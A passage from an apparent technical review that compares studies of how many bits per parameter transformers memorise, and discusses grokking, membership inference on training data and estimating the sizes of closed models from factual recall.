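### A fair comparison with two bits per weight

To compare a transformer fairly with the linear classifier's 2 labels per weight, a study must use the same unit, count parameters the same way, and apply the same criterion of success. It must also distinguish what the weights can store from what training gets them to store, and account for numerical precision. The transformer studies differ on most of these points.

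| Study | Parameters counted | Criterion | Times each item appears | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | all | total information | about 400,000 for a million-parameter model at capacity | 3.5 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | trained only | total information | varies with dataset size | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | all but unused embeddings | total information | 1,000 or 100 | 2 or 1 |
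| Basareh and colleagues | all | every answer right | up to 40,000 | 2.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | all | 90 per cent of each sequence | fewer for rarer sequences | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | all | total information | up to 5,000 | 0.785 |

Units matter because a fact can carry far more information than a binary label. The transformer that stores 0.16 facts per parameter holds about as many bits per parameter as a linear classifier that stores 2 labels per weight.

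The difference between 152 and 2.2 bits in the experiments by Basareh and colleagues comes entirely from which parameters are counted. Similarly, the largest adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on their small model stores 3.4 bits per trained parameter, but only about 0.3 bits per parameter if the frozen weights are counted too. Allen-Zhu and Li reasonably leave out embeddings for tokens that never occur in their data, since those embeddings could not have stored any of the facts. This reduces the count for the smallest standard GPT-2 model from 124 million to 88 million parameters.

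A criterion based on total information counts partly remembered data, so it raises the linear classifier's figure too. At load 3 (three labels per weight), Gardner and Derrida estimate that the best weights get 3.3 per cent of random labels wrong. Correcting these errors takes about 0.21 further bits per label, so the weights supply at most about 0.79 bits per label, or 2.4 bits per weight. This is the number to compare with the 3.5 bits that Morris and colleagues found.

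The effect is about as large in the transformer experiments. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored 93 per cent of the information in 1,600 sequences, or 1.9 bits per trained parameter. With twice as many sequences it stored 54 per cent, or 2.2 bits. In the biography experiments, recall was nearly perfect up to 1.8 bits per parameter, while the total could reach 2.3. The criterion therefore explains differences of perhaps a fifth, too little to account for the gap between 2 and 3.5 bits per parameter.

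Unlike a linear classifier with real-valued weights, a transformer can have solutions that training is unlikely to find, such as the constructions with only about √P weights. Measured capacity therefore depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Allen-Zhu and Li doubled the capacity by showing each fact ten times as often. Basareh and colleagues found that when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as P^0.75 instead of logarithmically, so poor tuning can make larger models appear to store less per parameter.

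Limited training probably explains part of the low result from Nguyen and colleagues. By their fitted line, a twelve-layer model with a million parameters memorises the 10,000 most common sequences, the rarest of which appears only about 400 times in training. Their criterion raises the estimate by counting a sequence predicted with 90 per cent accuracy as 100 bits, when it supplies only about 53. It also lowers the estimate by ignoring sequences below the threshold, even if the model has memorised part of them.

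The 0.785 bits that Song and Ye measured are harder to explain. They used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables a fifth of the feed-forward units at each step. Both hinder memorisation. Their measure also subtracts bits when the model is confident and wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues count a sequence as zero if the model predicts it worse than chance. Song and Ye did not vary these choices in their capacity runs, so how much each contributed is unknown. They used 32-bit weights, so low precision is not the cause.

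Precision has little effect on capacity above 8 bits. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by 9 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained models to 8 bits per parameter without losing facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Even at 8 bits, the facts fill only a quarter of the memory. A linear classifier with one-bit weights can in principle fill 83 per cent of its memory, although the best algorithm with a proven guarantee reaches only 33 per cent.

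The difference between 3.5 bits for random tokens and 2.2 for facts remains unexplained. Both parameter counts include embeddings, and Basareh and colleagues trained for a long time with carefully chosen settings. Their models were much narrower, and each fact required only one prediction, compared with 64 for a random sequence. None of these studies trained the same model on both kinds of data.

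Well-trained transformers store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, compared with 2 to 2.4 for a linear classifier and an estimated 2.3 to 4.2 for two-layer networks with smooth or ReLU units. A large linear associative memory stores less, at 0.72 bits per weight. The transformer's nonlinear layers seem to add little raw storage per parameter beyond that of simpler trained networks.

### From memorising to generalising

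Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, where a model can predict a sentence either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned general patterns of the language. They separated the two by comparing each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. They counted as stored only the bits by which the smaller model predicted its training sequences better than the reference did.

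As the training set grew, this memorised information rose to near the capacity measured on random tokens and then fell. Error on new text rose as the dataset's information approached the model's capacity, and fell once the dataset exceeded it. This resembles the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold, but with the limit measured in bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between examples to save space, which produces general rules.

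Song and Ye tested how far capacity alone can predict grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and gives the right answers to new ones only much later. They used division modulo a prime number p, a task with an exact rule on which networks sometimes grok, and trained on half of all possible pairs. For p = 113, the training labels carry about 43,000 bits, so memorising them takes about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Models above this size could still learn the rule without delay, so having enough capacity to memorise the training set was not sufficient for grokking.

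The speed of memorisation turned out to be a better guide. Let f be the fraction of a model's capacity that a random dataset fills. The number of passes through the data needed to memorise it was about

12 e^(11f),

for values of f up to 0.51. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,000. Larger models therefore memorise the same data faster. Grokking began near the size at which memorising random labels became faster than learning the rule. Over ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99, but grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted.

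A model can generalise before it reaches its storage capacity. If the rule is quicker to learn than the examples, gradient descent can find the rule while the model still has plenty of capacity to memorise them.

The speed of memorisation also depends on what the model has learned before. Nguyen and colleagues switched their models to a new set of random sequences halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, although the old sequences contained no information about the new ones. The largest one-layer model memorised some new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once. Combining the feed-forward weights from before the switch with the attention weights from the end of training restored some memory of the old sequences. This suggests that the feed-forward layers store the sequences and the attention layers learn a reusable way of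 identifying them.

### Detecting training data

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method classifies a text as training data if the model's prediction error on it is below a cutoff. This works well when the training set is small compared with the model's capacity, because the model then predicts its training texts much better than new ones.

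Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the method's F1 score, which combines the share of training texts it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. As printed, the formula gives nearly perfect detection for an infinitely large dataset, the opposite of what they found. With its ratio inverted and two of its constants exchanged, it reproduces their own predictions:

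F1 ≈ ½ [1 + 1.34 σ(33.1 × (0.034 − P/N))]

Here P is the number of 64-token training sequences, N is the number of parameters and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The formula predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 for two larger models. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55, and the one with 124 million scored 0.98, 0.66 and 0.53. The predictions were accurate near both ends and too high in the middle. The lowest prediction corresponds to about 7 training tokens per parameter. Language models are now commonly trained on more than 100, where the formula predicts a score no better than guessing.

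This applies to an average training text and to one simple method. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could hold, still reproduced a whole Japanese sequence when given only its first token. Seventeen of the twenty sequences it had memorised best contained text in languages other than English, which were rare in its training data.

An adapter's capacity matters for privacy because people often publish adapters trained on private data. The Qwen adapter had 550,000 trained parameters and reached 2.5 bits per parameter with longer training, so it could hold about 170 kilobytes of training data. Better training might store more, so the only certain limit is the size of the adapter file.

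How much an adapter stores also depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of a training task. Supervised training, which shows the model the right answers, stored 92 per cent of the secret information. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards only answers the model produces itself, stored none of it, because the model rarely or never produced the secrets.

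### Estimating the size of closed models

If each fact takes up a roughly fixed number of parameters, the number of facts a model knows indicates its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this to estimate the sizes of models whose developers do not disclose them. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure and tested 93 open models of known size on them. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

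The estimates are rough, with a 90 per cent prediction interval extending about threefold in either direction. They depend on this fitted line, not on a particular number of bits per parameter. They will also be too low for a model that refuses to answer some questions. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than parameters used per token, which agrees with the biography experiments. Newer models did not score noticeably higher than older ones of the same size, although smaller models have improved quickly on reasoning tests.
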